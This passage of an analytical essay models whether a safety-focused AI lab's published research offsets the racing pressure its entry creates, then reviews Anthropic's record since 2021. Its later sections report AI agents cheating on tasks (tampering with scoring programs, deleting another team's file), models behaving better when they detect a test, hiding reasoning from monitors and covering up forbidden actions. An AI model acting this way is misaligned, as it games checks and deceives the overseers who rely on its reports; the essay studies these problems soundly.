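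#### Sharing the method or keeping it

The new lab could also keep its method to itself and rely on the selection effect. All three labs would still choose the same speed, since A multiplies a lab's whole payoff and doesn't change which speed is best. But the new lab wins only a third of the time, so its own A would have to be 33% higher than its rivals' to undo the harm of its entry, whereas an 11% increase is enough if it shares the method.

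If one incumbent adopts the method and the other ignores it, the break-even is 17%. So under winner-only risk, the size of the improvement and the share of labs that use it trade off one for one. This is only true because the labs are equally likely to win. If one lab were faster than the others, a method it ignored would do less good.

#### Labs that don't mind losing

In this model, a lab is as unhappy about a rival's safe success as about a catastrophe. That is maximum enmity, in the sense that Armstrong and colleagues used, and it is why the model gives such grim results. (Even with A at 1, two labs have a one in three chance of disaster.)

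If a lab instead gets 1 − e when a rival succeeds safely, the same steps give a safety level of

A × n / (n + e(n − 1))

and the results look less extreme.

| Enmity, e | Safe outcome with two labs | Safe outcome with three labs | Break-even rise in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667A | 0.600A | 11.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.800A | 0.750A | 6.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.952A | 0.938A | 1.6% |

Labs race less when they don't mind losing much, so a new competitor does less damage and smaller spillovers are enough to offset it. The rest of the calculations keep e at 1, so they probably overstate the harm from racing pressure if real labs care about anything besides winning. On the other hand, the contest rule lets a slow lab win quite often. If the fastest lab nearly always won, the labs would race harder.

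### When the spillover only makes haste safer

A published method could lower d instead of raising A. Suppose a flaw in a common training method makes some models deceptive, however slowly the lab works. Fixing that flaw raises A. But automated tests that check a model in a day instead of a month mostly lower d, because a lab that uses them sacrifices less by hurrying.

In the model, lowering d does not improve safety at first. The formula for speed, p, has d in the denominator, so if a method halves d, every lab doubles its speed. Safety depends on d and p only through their product, which stays the same, so the extra speed fully offsets the reduction in d (complete risk compensation).

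Trammell explains a similar result in *Notes on risk compensation* with a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes. If farmers find a cheaper way to grow carrots, some shoppers will spend the same amount on carrots, get more of them, and buy as many potatoes as before. In this analogy, carrots are speed and potatoes are safety. A lower d lets the labs move faster at the same level of safety, and they take the whole gain as speed.

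Labs can do this only until they reach the performance limit. Suppose that a third lab has joined two others and that A and d both equal 1.

| d after the new lab publishes | Speed of each lab | Chance of a safe outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 60% |
| 0.33 | 1 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 80% |

The two incumbents had a 67% chance of a safe outcome on their own, so adding the third lab improves safety only if d falls below a third. The first 60% of the reduction in d yields only speed, and any further reduction makes the outcome safer than it was with two labs.

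If d had been below a third from the start, both incumbents would already have been going at full speed, and an equal third lab wouldn't have increased the risk. So under winner-only risk, a lab that joins others already going at full speed needs no spillovers to break even, and any safety research it publishes is a net gain.

This version leaves out two things that could make a lower d more useful. Labs can't respond instantly, so they may use the safer method at the old speed for months or years. Labs may also have goals besides winning. But this version also leaves out a drawback of everyone going faster, which is that society has less time to prepare.

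Real safety methods probably affect both A and d. In this model, only the effect on A matters until the labs reach their limit, so a lab that wants the benefit of its publications to outweigh the racing pressure from its entry should prefer research on dangers that slower development wouldn't remove. This is slightly odd, because people who worry about races are usually thinking of the dangers of haste.

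### If the new lab goes more slowly

Now let the third lab commit to a fixed speed, c, that is lower than the 0.4 it would otherwise choose. Keep d at 1. Each incumbent faces one rival at speed p and another at speed c, so P is p + c. The condition for the best speed becomes

3p² + (2c − 1)p − c = 0

If c is 0.1, each incumbent chooses a speed of 0.359, up from 0.333 before the newcomer arrived. The next table sets A to 1 and separates the selection effect from the racing pressure. The selection effect is the change when the new lab arrives and the incumbents keep their old speed, and the racing pressure is the further change when they speed up to their new speed.

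| New lab's speed | It wins | Selection effect (points) | Racing pressure (points) | Chance of a safe outcome | Break-even rise in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new lab | – | – | – | 66.7% | – |
| 0.1 | 12% | +3.0 | −2.5 | 67.2% | None |
| 0.2 | 21% | +3.1 | −3.7 | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.3 | 28% | +1.0 | −4.2 | 63.5% | 5.0% |
| 0.4 | 33% | −2.5 | −4.2 | 60.0% | 11.1% |

The selection effect is largest at a speed of about 0.15, because a slower lab would be safer but would hardly ever win, and a faster one would have less of a safety advantage over its rivals. At 0.4 the effect is negative, because the newcomer is going faster than the incumbents were before it joined.

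A new lab that publishes nothing still raises the chance of a safe outcome if its speed is below about 0.16. At that speed it is less than half as fast as the incumbents and wins about 18% of the time. The benefit is largest at a speed of about 0.08, where the chance of a safe outcome rises by only 0.6 percentage points.

A public project could move that slowly more easily than a company could. According to UChicago News, Switzerland is pursuing something like the safety-first government project that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues studied.

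The rows for 0.3 and 0.4 are more relevant to a lab that wants to stay near the frontier. A lab that goes at 0.3 needs a spillover of 5%, and one that goes at 0.4 needs 11%. The extra speed is worth it only if it lets the lab publish enough additional research to cover the difference. The claim that good safety research needs frontier models is a reason to expect some gain from going faster, but that gain could still be too small.

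These numbers are for a lab whose rivals believe it will stay slow. If they expect it to speed up once it has caught up, they will race as though it had already sped up. The model sets the newcomer's A equal to everyone else's, although a lab that is better at safety could have a higher A. It also leaves out any influence the newcomer's caution has on the incumbents' values.

### When any lab can cause the catastrophe

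Under any-lab risk, each lab's payoff is its chance of winning times the chance that all of the labs' systems are safe. Its rivals' safety multiplies this payoff by a number that the lab can't change, so its best speed is the same as before. Total safety is the product over the labs:

(A × n / (2n − 1))ⁿ

With A at 0.6, each of two labs has a 40% chance of being safe, and the chance that both are safe is 16%. When an equal third lab joins, each lab's chance falls to 36%, and the chance that all three are safe falls to about 5%. Getting back to 16% would require raising A by 51%, to about 0.905, compared with the 11% increase that was enough under winner-only risk.

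Going slowly helps less here too. A newcomer at a speed of 0.1 needed no spillover under winner-only risk, but now has to raise A by about 26%. Part of this increase is artificial, because the model assigns a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe even to a lab at a speed near zero, and a lab that never builds a powerful system can't really be that dangerous.

When A is above about 0.7, no increase in A can offset the effect of adding an equal third lab. A new lab might still break even when systems are fairly safe, because it could also lower d if its rivals are near their performance limit.

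Suppose A is 1, d is 0.05, and every lab is already going at full speed. Each lab then has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, so two labs have a combined risk of 9.75% and three have 14.3%. There is no racing pressure, since nobody can go faster, and the third lab adds only the danger of its own system. How much it has to reduce the danger depends on who uses its method:

- If all three labs use it, it has to cut each lab's risk from 5% to 3.4%.
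- If one incumbent ignores it, the other two labs have to reach 2.5%.
- If both incumbents ignore it, the new lab has to be perfectly safe.

When risks are this low, they roughly add up, so a lab that joins n others has to cut everyone's risk by about 1/(n + 1). That is a third for the third lab and a quarter for the fourth. These cuts are much larger than the ones in the winner-only model, and they are needed even though the new lab makes nobody race harder.

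The calculation treats the labs' risks as independent. If the labs would fail for the same reasons, spillovers more easily offset the added risk, because a third system adds less danger and a published fix for the shared problem helps all the labs.

### From the published improvement to the real one

So far the break-even spillover is the improvement that labs end up with. A lab's published work has to be worth more than that, because somebody else would have done part of it, some rivals won't use it, and those who do may respond by taking more risk. A rough conversion is

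published improvement needed = break-even spillover / (share additional × share adopted × share not offset)

When the equal third lab enters under winner-only risk, the labs' average A has to rise from 0.6 to 0.667 to break even, an increase of 6.7 percentage points. The 0.6 already includes everything other people would have discovered without the new lab.

Suppose that 40% of what the lab publishes is additional, that one of the two incumbents ignores it, and that the labs that use it lose 30% of the gain by taking more risk. The published work would then have to be worth about 36 points. About 14 of these are additional, and 10 remain after the labs take more risk. Two of the three labs get those 10 points, so the average gain across all three is 6.7.

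To get the 11% improvement it needs, the lab has to publish work worth 60%. If its rivals also cut their own safety research in response, so that only 20% is additional on balance, the requirement doubles.

All three shares are guesses. The 30% offset is close to what *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds in its calibrated race. In the small model, the offset is zero for a method that raises A and complete for one that lowers d, at least below the performance limit. A single number for all safety research is therefore a compromise.

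Multiplying averages can also be misleading. Rivals are most eager to adopt methods that improve their products, and somebody would soon have developed those methods anyway. Suppose half of a lab's research is commercially useful. Every lab adopts it, but only 10% of it is additional. The other half concerns dangers that customers don't notice. Of that half, 70% is additional, but only the new lab, one of three, uses it.

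On average, 40% of the research is additional and labs adopt 67% of it. Multiplying these averages gives 27%, but calculating separately for each half of the research shows that only 17% is both additional and in use. A cautious lab could therefore have a good record on both originality and adoption and still contribute much less than one would expect from the two records. Checking this would require looking at individual methods.

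Under any-lab risk, the conversion is worse than this, because a shared average doesn't help much if one lab stays dangerous. The three cases above, with 3.4%, 2.5% and perfect safety, are a better guide.

### Break-even in the calibrated race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports the effect of an extra lab and the effect of better safety research separately, but it uses the same scenario for both. Combining the two sets of results gives another estimate of the break-even spillover.

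A third racing lab raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. To offset this, the lab's publications would have to raise everyone's safety yield enough to bring the risk back to 53%. The risk is 59% at 1.5 times the baseline yield and 44% at twice the baseline, so the break-even point lies between them, at about 1.7 times the baseline by the paper's formulas.

The same method works for other kinds of entrant. The figures in the first and last rows come from the paper's formulas. The middle rows are rougher because they assume that a higher yield reduces the total hazard by the same proportion as when all three labs race.

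| New lab | Risk before and after it joins | Yield needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Third lab, racing like the others | 53% → 75% | About 1.7 times baseline |
| Third lab, 10% of its compute on capability research | 53% → 68% | About 1.5 |
| Third lab, 5% on capability research | 53% → 65% | About 1.4 |
| Third lab, 0.06% on capability research | 53% → 57% | About 1.1 |
| Fourth lab, racing like the others | 75% → 81% | About 1.2 |

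These yields already account for labs speeding up when safety research improves. If the three racing labs kept to their old speed, about 1.5 times the baseline would be enough, instead of 1.7. The conversion here should therefore leave out the share that isn't offset and use only the other two shares. If every lab adopts the research but only 40% of it is additional, the new lab's publications would have to raise the yield by about 175% for a net rise of 70%.

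A 70% rise would be hard for one lab to produce, since even five times as much computing power for safety research makes labs learn only 60% faster. But a fourth lab needs to produce a rise of only about 20%, which a few important methods might provide. As in the small model, a lab that joins a crowded race has less added racing pressure to offset.

#### How much depends on the scenario

The table assumes that the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead adds a fixed danger, the third lab still breaks even at about 1.7 times the baseline yield. The fourth lab now raises the risk from 75% to about 83% and breaks even at about 1.3 times the baseline yield, so the advantage of joining later is smaller.

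The length of the takeoff also matters. If it took 12 months at full speed instead of 18, and the contest were just as sensitive to speed, three labs would already put as much computing power as they could into capability research. A fourth would then add no racing pressure, and in the version where it also adds no danger of its own, it would break even without publishing anything. If the takeoff took 36 months, the three labs would put only 33% of their computing power into capability research, so a newcomer could make them go much faster.

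The timing of the research is just as important. The yields in the table apply from the first day of the takeoff. If the labs take 18 months and the new methods arrive halfway through, the methods would have to raise the yield to 2.4 times the baseline to produce as much extra knowledge by the end as a yield of 1.7 from the start. Even then, the labs would be worse off because they would have spent the first nine months without the extra protection.

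Nobody knows the real starting level of risk. All of these figures start from a 75% chance of catastrophe, and the paper doesn't report how its 25% version responds to a higher yield, so 1.7 shouldn't be used as an estimate for the real world. It is safer to conclude that an equal third lab needs a large improvement in everyone's safety research, while a slower or later one needs much less.

#### More safety research instead of better research

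A new lab could also try to make its rivals do more safety research. If all three racing labs spent 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would be 53.6%, almost exactly what it was with two labs. A rule might make rivals do this, but publishing papers doesn't, and could even give them an excuse to do less.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* uses the same figure to judge the White House Accord. The accord's audits can reduce risk only through safety work, because they don't change how much each lab gains from going faster. If the audits somehow led every lab to spend five times as much on safety, that would roughly cancel the effect of one extra competitor.

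## What does the record since 2021 show?

Break-even depends partly on how much rivals use a cautious lab's safety research and how much the lab's presence makes them hurry. Anthropic has published safety research and competed with larger labs since soon after its founding in 2021, so its record is the best place to look for evidence of both.

### Which results did rivals use?

A citation shows only that a rival knew about a paper. The rival may also repeat or extend the work, or use the method on a model it offers to the public. Only use in a public model lowers the danger, and companies rarely document it.

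Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022, is the best-documented case. A year later, Google's report on its first Gemini models (Gemini Team 2023, *Gemini*) described a loosely inspired method for producing safety training data. Google's developers used versions of their own content policy as the constitution and had a language model revise answers and choose between them. They reported that the whole recipe fixed most of the harmful text responses they had identified in Gemini Pro, with no noticeable loss of helpfulness. This is close to the spillover assumed in models of AI competition, since a direct competitor read about a method, adapted it and released a product that it believed was safer.

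The Chinese lab DeepSeek also used the approach, but mainly to improve the quality of its model's answers. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes having the model vote on its own answers to questions that have no clear test of correctness, which improved its scores on subjective evaluations.

Google researchers also tested the central idea, replacing human ratings with ratings from an AI. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF*, found that people preferred summaries from a model trained this way to those from a baseline model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human ratings. At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, discussed Constitutional AI as related work, objected that broad principles leave a lot to the AI judge's discretion, and used detailed rules instead. This is weaker evidence of a spillover,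 because OpenAI might have built the same system without Anthropic.

Someone else would probably have combined written rules with AI judges fairly soon. Three months before Anthropic's paper, DeepMind had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained to follow 23 rules, with people judging whether it broke them. So Anthropic may have brought this method forward by months rather than years.

#### Sparse autoencoders

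Interpretability methods spread quickly, but mostly between research teams. A single neuron in a language model often seems to respond to several unrelated things, which makes the model hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct the model's internal activity from a much larger set of units, using only a few at a time. Each of these units tends to represent one recognisable concept.

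In October 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues) used a sparse autoencoder to break a small language model's internal activity into parts that people could interpret. By the following summer, OpenAI had trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million units on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind had released more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models. But Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), working outside the big labs, had posted similar results a few weeks before Anthropic did. The idea was already spreading, and Anthropic's main contribution may have been to persuade other companies that it deserved a lot of computing power.

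Later results were disappointing. In 2025, Google DeepMind's researchers found that simpler detectors did better on practical tasks such as spotting harmful requests. That December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could help solve directly.

Some researchers now doubt the original reason for using sparse autoencoders. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and that researchers can study most neurons as they are. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested this in Anthropic's fellowship programme in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Ordinary neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than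 classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

If Cammarata is right, Anthropic's papers helped send several labs on a long detour. The models of spillovers in earlier sections don't allow for this, because in them shared research can only add to what labs know about safety. But publication also let people at other organisations find the weaknesses, which Anthropic might have taken longer to do alone.

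#### Tools that other people can run

Using a tool with working code takes less expertise than implementing a method from a paper. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, which uses language models to simulate situations in which another model might misbehave. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later used it to test GPT-6 Astra, a model from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, before its release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, with its cyber safeguards turned off, the model attacked unauthorised targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. Petri simulated everything, so no real system was at risk.

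In this case, a government body used Anthropic's tool to find a problem in a rival's system, which reduces danger only if the rival or a regulator acts on the finding. In the models, by contrast, the rival adopts the method itself.

Individual results also influenced other labs. In a talk on *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the head of Google DeepMind's interpretability team said that one of the case studies that changed his thinking was Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Anthropic had suppressed the internal signals associated with that recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked whether the model then behaved worse.

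Progress is hard to attribute to one lab when researchers work together this much. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) set out a joint agenda written by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities. Rivals can also buy expertise. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported on talks between OpenAI and Goodfire, Cammarata's employer, about an acquisition or partnership. With Goodfire's researchers, OpenAI would have less need of Anthropic's papers.

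### Anthropic's change of plan

In 2025, Amodei wrote that several recent breakthroughs had convinced him that interpretability was on the right track and had a real chance of success. His company's interpretability team now describes a narrower aim. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to work mainly towards fully understanding how neural networks operate, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. This has proved difficult, and over the past year the team has moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months.

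One reason is that developers may soon learn less from reading a model's written reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Another reason is that models have attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" when they did so.

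Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language has been more successful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training two copies of a model together. One turns a pattern of internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. A better reconstruction means the description contains more information about the pattern. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this.

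Lindsey reports that tools for translating a model's internal activity into descriptions are forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but that they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. One reason to treat the descriptions carefully is that the tools' training doesn't directly reward them for being true.

This is mixed evidence for the spillover argument. The most imitated part of the research programme hasn't yet produced the understanding its supporters hoped for, but the lab that developed a later method already uses it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and some trained translators for popular open models, so a rival could build something similar. It would have to train translators on its own models, though, and a working monitor would take a lot of engineering beyond what the paper provides.

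### How much do the labs publish?

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted 80 papers on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, or between two and three a month from all three companies together. More recent figures aren't directly comparable. In early December 2026, Anthropic's *Research* page listed 50 posts by its alignment team, 35 by its interpretability team and 39 by the Frontier Red Team, which tests how capable and dangerous models are.

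Publication counts are a poor measure of spillovers because a brief update counts as much as Constitutional AI, but small updates can matter. In 2026, Anthropic published the J-lens, a technique for reading out the concepts that a model represents partway through its calculations. People outside the company posted an improved version, the R-lens, on the forum LessWrong. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) used that improvement to develop a better version, and released the code and a demonstration on an open Chinese model. They asked readers to treat the result as preliminary, like findings shared at a lab meeting. In the models, research flows from the cautious lab to everyone else, but here Anthropic also benefited from outside work.

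Labs have different rules about what they release. In a 2023 statement of its views, Anthropic said it generally didn't publish capability research because it didn't want to speed up progress. Google DeepMind also became more careful about publishing, but for a competitive reason. It had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic, according to the Financial Times' *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race* (2025). Emery-Xu and colleagues' history of the atomic bomb suggests we should expect such restrictions as a race becomes more serious.

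Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever started with two others in 2024, is a useful comparison with Anthropic. The founders of both companies left established firms and said they wanted to put safety first. But Safe Superintelligence planned to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, and it has published little. Without products, it takes no customers from its rivals, which removes one source of racing pressure. It still competes for researchers and chips, though, and its rivals have to guess how far it has got. A lab like this gives others very little safety research to use, so nearly all the good it does has to come from winning in place of a less safe lab.

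### Did Anthropic make the others hurry?

The most direct evidence comes from the first version of Claude, which Anthropic trained in the spring of 2022 and chose to use for safety research instead of launching. Hao and Warzel (2023), in The Atlantic's *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, reported that when OpenAI's leaders heard later in 2022 that Anthropic was developing a chatbot, they told their employees to launch one within weeks. The result was ChatGPT, whose success alarmed Google and started the commercial race.

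Anthropic's restraint therefore didn't reassure OpenAI, which reacted to a product it expected Anthropic to release. This resembles the problem of hidden progress in Fudenberg and Koh's model, except that OpenAI was responding to a rumour. Anthropic's delay may even have made things worse, because OpenAI could still win by releasing first.

The rumour probably changed the date by only months, since OpenAI had already trained GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. That release might well have set off the same race. This is also only one decision, and the people who described it to journalists may have had their own reasons to blame competition.

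#### The argument over Claude 3

In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 and reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most of the common tests. Some people in the AI safety community were upset, because they had understood that Anthropic would avoid advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic's defenders replied that GPT-4 was already a year old and Claude 3 was only slightly better.

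The charge of "race dynamics" is too vague to test, but a more specific question is what OpenAI would have cut if it had decided to launch its next model three months early. It needed a model better than Claude 3, so safety testing and product development were easier to shorten than the main training. OpenAI could also have given capability research the new staff and computing power that would otherwise have gone to alignment. It was less likely to move its alignment researchers, who have different skills and motives.

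Ten weeks after Claude 3 came out, OpenAI launched GPT-4o. The Washington Post's *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* (2024) reported that the company had squeezed its testing for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners. In the month of the launch, it also disbanded its team working on how to control much more capable AI. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, complained that safety had become a lower priority than products.

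Both events fit the critics' prediction, but neither shows that Claude 3 was the cause. OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests it was thinking at least as much about Google as about Claude 3. The team's leaders had been in conflict with OpenAI's management for months. Leike, a prominent safety researcher, then left OpenAI for Anthropic.

A more recent cluster of releases is equally hard to interpret. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists five new models from Google and OpenAI between 10 and 18 November 2026, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. The labs may have been racing, or they may have already finished the models and chosen the dates to attract attention. A lab can move an announcement by a week without training or testing the model any faster.

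#### Did the founders start the race?

A more serious charge concerns what Anthropic's founders did before they left OpenAI. Four of them, including Amodei, helped write the January 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed that language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and parameters. Amodei's team then built GPT-3. According to Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), he wanted to use all ten thousand chips in OpenAI's new supercomputer at once, while colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. He argued that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible but delay releasing the model, so that it would have a lead and time to work on safety.

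OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020. According to Hao, researchers at Google, DeepMind and Facebook then asked for more resources to build large language models, and DeepMind agreed to its researchers' request. Critics conclude that people who wanted more time for safety showed everyone how to develop AI faster.

OpenAI may have brought large language models forward by a year or more, though nobody can test what would have happened without it. The usual objection is that somebody else would have done the same, since Google had invented the transformer, the design that all these models use, and had far more money. But Hao thinks that neither Silicon Valley nor China would have spent such huge sums without OpenAI's example, and Google's leaders turned down a proposal to pool their computing power until after ChatGPT came out.

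The charge has limited bearing on the effect of founding a new lab, because all of this happened while the founders worked for an incumbent and would have happened even if they had never started Anthropic. Their departure also took the leaders of the GPT-3 project away from OpenAI, which may have slowed it for a while. The episode is better evidence about the idea of getting ahead in order to be safe. Amodei's team did get ahead, but the lead was short and their success gave rivals a reason to follow.

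### Are rivals' models safer now?

Gray Swan, an AI safety company, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. It reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The results below date from December 2026.

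| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | Google | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In the table, OpenAI, Anthropic's oldest rival, now does better than Anthropic, while several other companies are far behind. The table doesn't show how much shared research contributed to these results, so it can't be used to test the race to the top.

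Suppose that published research halved the rate of cheating by every lab's models, from 20% to 10% at one lab and from 60% to 30% at another. A table of the new rates would show a large gap between the two labs but not the improvement. To measure the improvement, we would need to know how often these labs' models would have cheated without the research, which is hard to estimate because every lab had access to the same papers.

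Differences within companies support this caution. Google's models had cheating rates from 8.0% to 62.8%, and Anthropic's Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as its Opus 5.5. Developers at one company can read the same papers for every model they train, so most of that variation must come from something other than access to research, such as when they trained the model or how much effort they put into preventing cheating.

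Small differences between the top models don't mean much. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, almost the same as Fable 5.2. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The order can also change with the type of test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions in the material they read.

#### Cheating depends on the test

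Other testers have found much more cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The five OpenAI and Anthropic models that the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks all tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks, varying only the instructions. Stricter instructions that included a warning that cheating meant automatic failure reduced the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more.

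Models may also behave better because they detect that they are being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task in which they could cheat by taking a forbidden shortcut, then added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative because they come from a few days of work on one task. But if they hold for other tests, a low cheating rate could mean that a lab has trained its model to behave well when it detects a test. On peralice's benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5, although the two are tied on Gray Swan's.

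### Problems that customers notice

Critics of the race to the top argue that competition fixes the problems customers complain about and leaves the rest unsolved. In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT made it excessively flattering. Users mocked it, Altman promised fixes within days, and OpenAI withdrew the update. Once one company solves a problem like this, its competitors have to solve it too.

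An agent that cheats is also bad for business, since customers want software that works, not just software that passes its tests. So commercial pressure would produce roughly the low cheating rates seen at OpenAI and Anthropic even if neither company learned anything from the other.

Monitorability is a better test of the criticism because customers can't easily see it. The two companies with the lowest cheating rates both report that at least one recent model reveals less of its thinking in writing, or can do more without writing anything. Competition hasn't prevented this, and may even encourage it if a model that writes down less is faster and cheaper to use.

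But visible and hidden problems can have the same cause. Faisal mentions Anthropic research, published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. If the problems do share a cause, a company that tries to please customers by stopping its models from cheating may also make them safer in ways customers never see. However, if developers punish only the cheating they catch, the model may learn to cheat undetected.

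The criticism seems right about the limits of commercial pressure, but less damaging to the case for published research. Companies that face no pressure to fix a hidden problem may still fix it if published research gives them a cheap method. Opinions about Anthropic depend on how much people think such methods can achieve. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the company looks good if the remaining problems are hard but within reach of its methods, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems are out of reach. He adds that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still be "insufficient to meet the moment".

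### How economists separated learning from rivalry

When an ordinary company does more research, other firms may likewise learn from it, and they may also lose customers to it. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated these two effects by relying on cases where firms with similar technology sold different products. IBM and Intel, for example, patented in related fields but mostly sold different products.

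They studied 715 American firms from 1981 to 2001. For each pair, they listed the share of each firm's patents in every field of technology and calculated

closeness = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a and b are the two lists. The result is 1 if the firms have the same mix of patents and 0 if their patents don't overlap at all. They then did the same with each firm's sales in different industries, which gave a separate measure of how closely the firms compete.

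Suppose that half of one firm's patents are in chips and half are in software, while all of another firm's are in chips. Their technological closeness is 0.5 / 0.707, or about 0.71. If the first firm sells only computers and the second sells only chips, their market closeness is zero. If the second firm has accumulated $100 million of research, it adds about $71 million to the pool that the first can learn from, and nothing to the pool of research by the first firm's competitors.

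Bloom and colleagues added up these contributions to give each firm a learning pool and a rivalry pool. A 10% larger learning pool was associated with a market value about 3.8% higher, and a 10% larger rivalry pool with one about 0.8% lower. Firms in a promising field might all do more research and become more valuable at the same time, which would look like learning. To address this, they used changes in federal and state tax credits, which made research cheaper for some firms than for others.

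"Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry" (2013) estimates that an extra dollar of research returned about 55% to society and 21% to the firm that paid for it, so the benefits of learning were much larger than the losses from rivalry. The paper also finds that smaller firms produced less benefit for others because they tended to work in technological niches. This gives some support to Anthropic's argument for staying near the frontier, since other labs can more easily use research on models like their own.

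The result doesn't carry over directly to AI safety. When a firm loses customers to a rival, the rival gains much of what the firm loses, but a lab that cuts its safety testing because of a rival may put everyone in more danger without benefiting anyone. Bloom and colleagues found some evidence that firms did more research when their competitors did. That is closer to racing pressure, but more research by a chip or drug maker doesn't usually threaten everyone.

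#### What a study of AI labs would need

There are too few frontier labs to copy this approach directly, but researchers could track individual safety methods instead. With 100 published methods and six labs, they would have 600 cases in which a lab either did or didn't adopt a method, and could record when and on which models. They would need the labs' internal records, because a company may use a method for years without mentioning it.

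They would also need to measure safety the same way for several years, using tests that models couldn't recognise as tests. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, which helps, but one set of results can't show a trend.

The hardest thing to find is an equivalent of the tax credits, something that changes how much safety research one lab publishes without directly changing how safe the others are. An embargo might work if it delayed the publication of some methods for reasons unrelated to their usefulness. Researchers could then check whether rivals' models were slower to improve on the problems those methods address. To study racing pressure, they could look for a lab whose launch was delayed by an accident, such as a late delivery of chips, and check whether its rivals spent longer on testing. Evaluators with the kind of access that Amodei has proposed could collect much of this data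 if the labs let them share their findings with each other.
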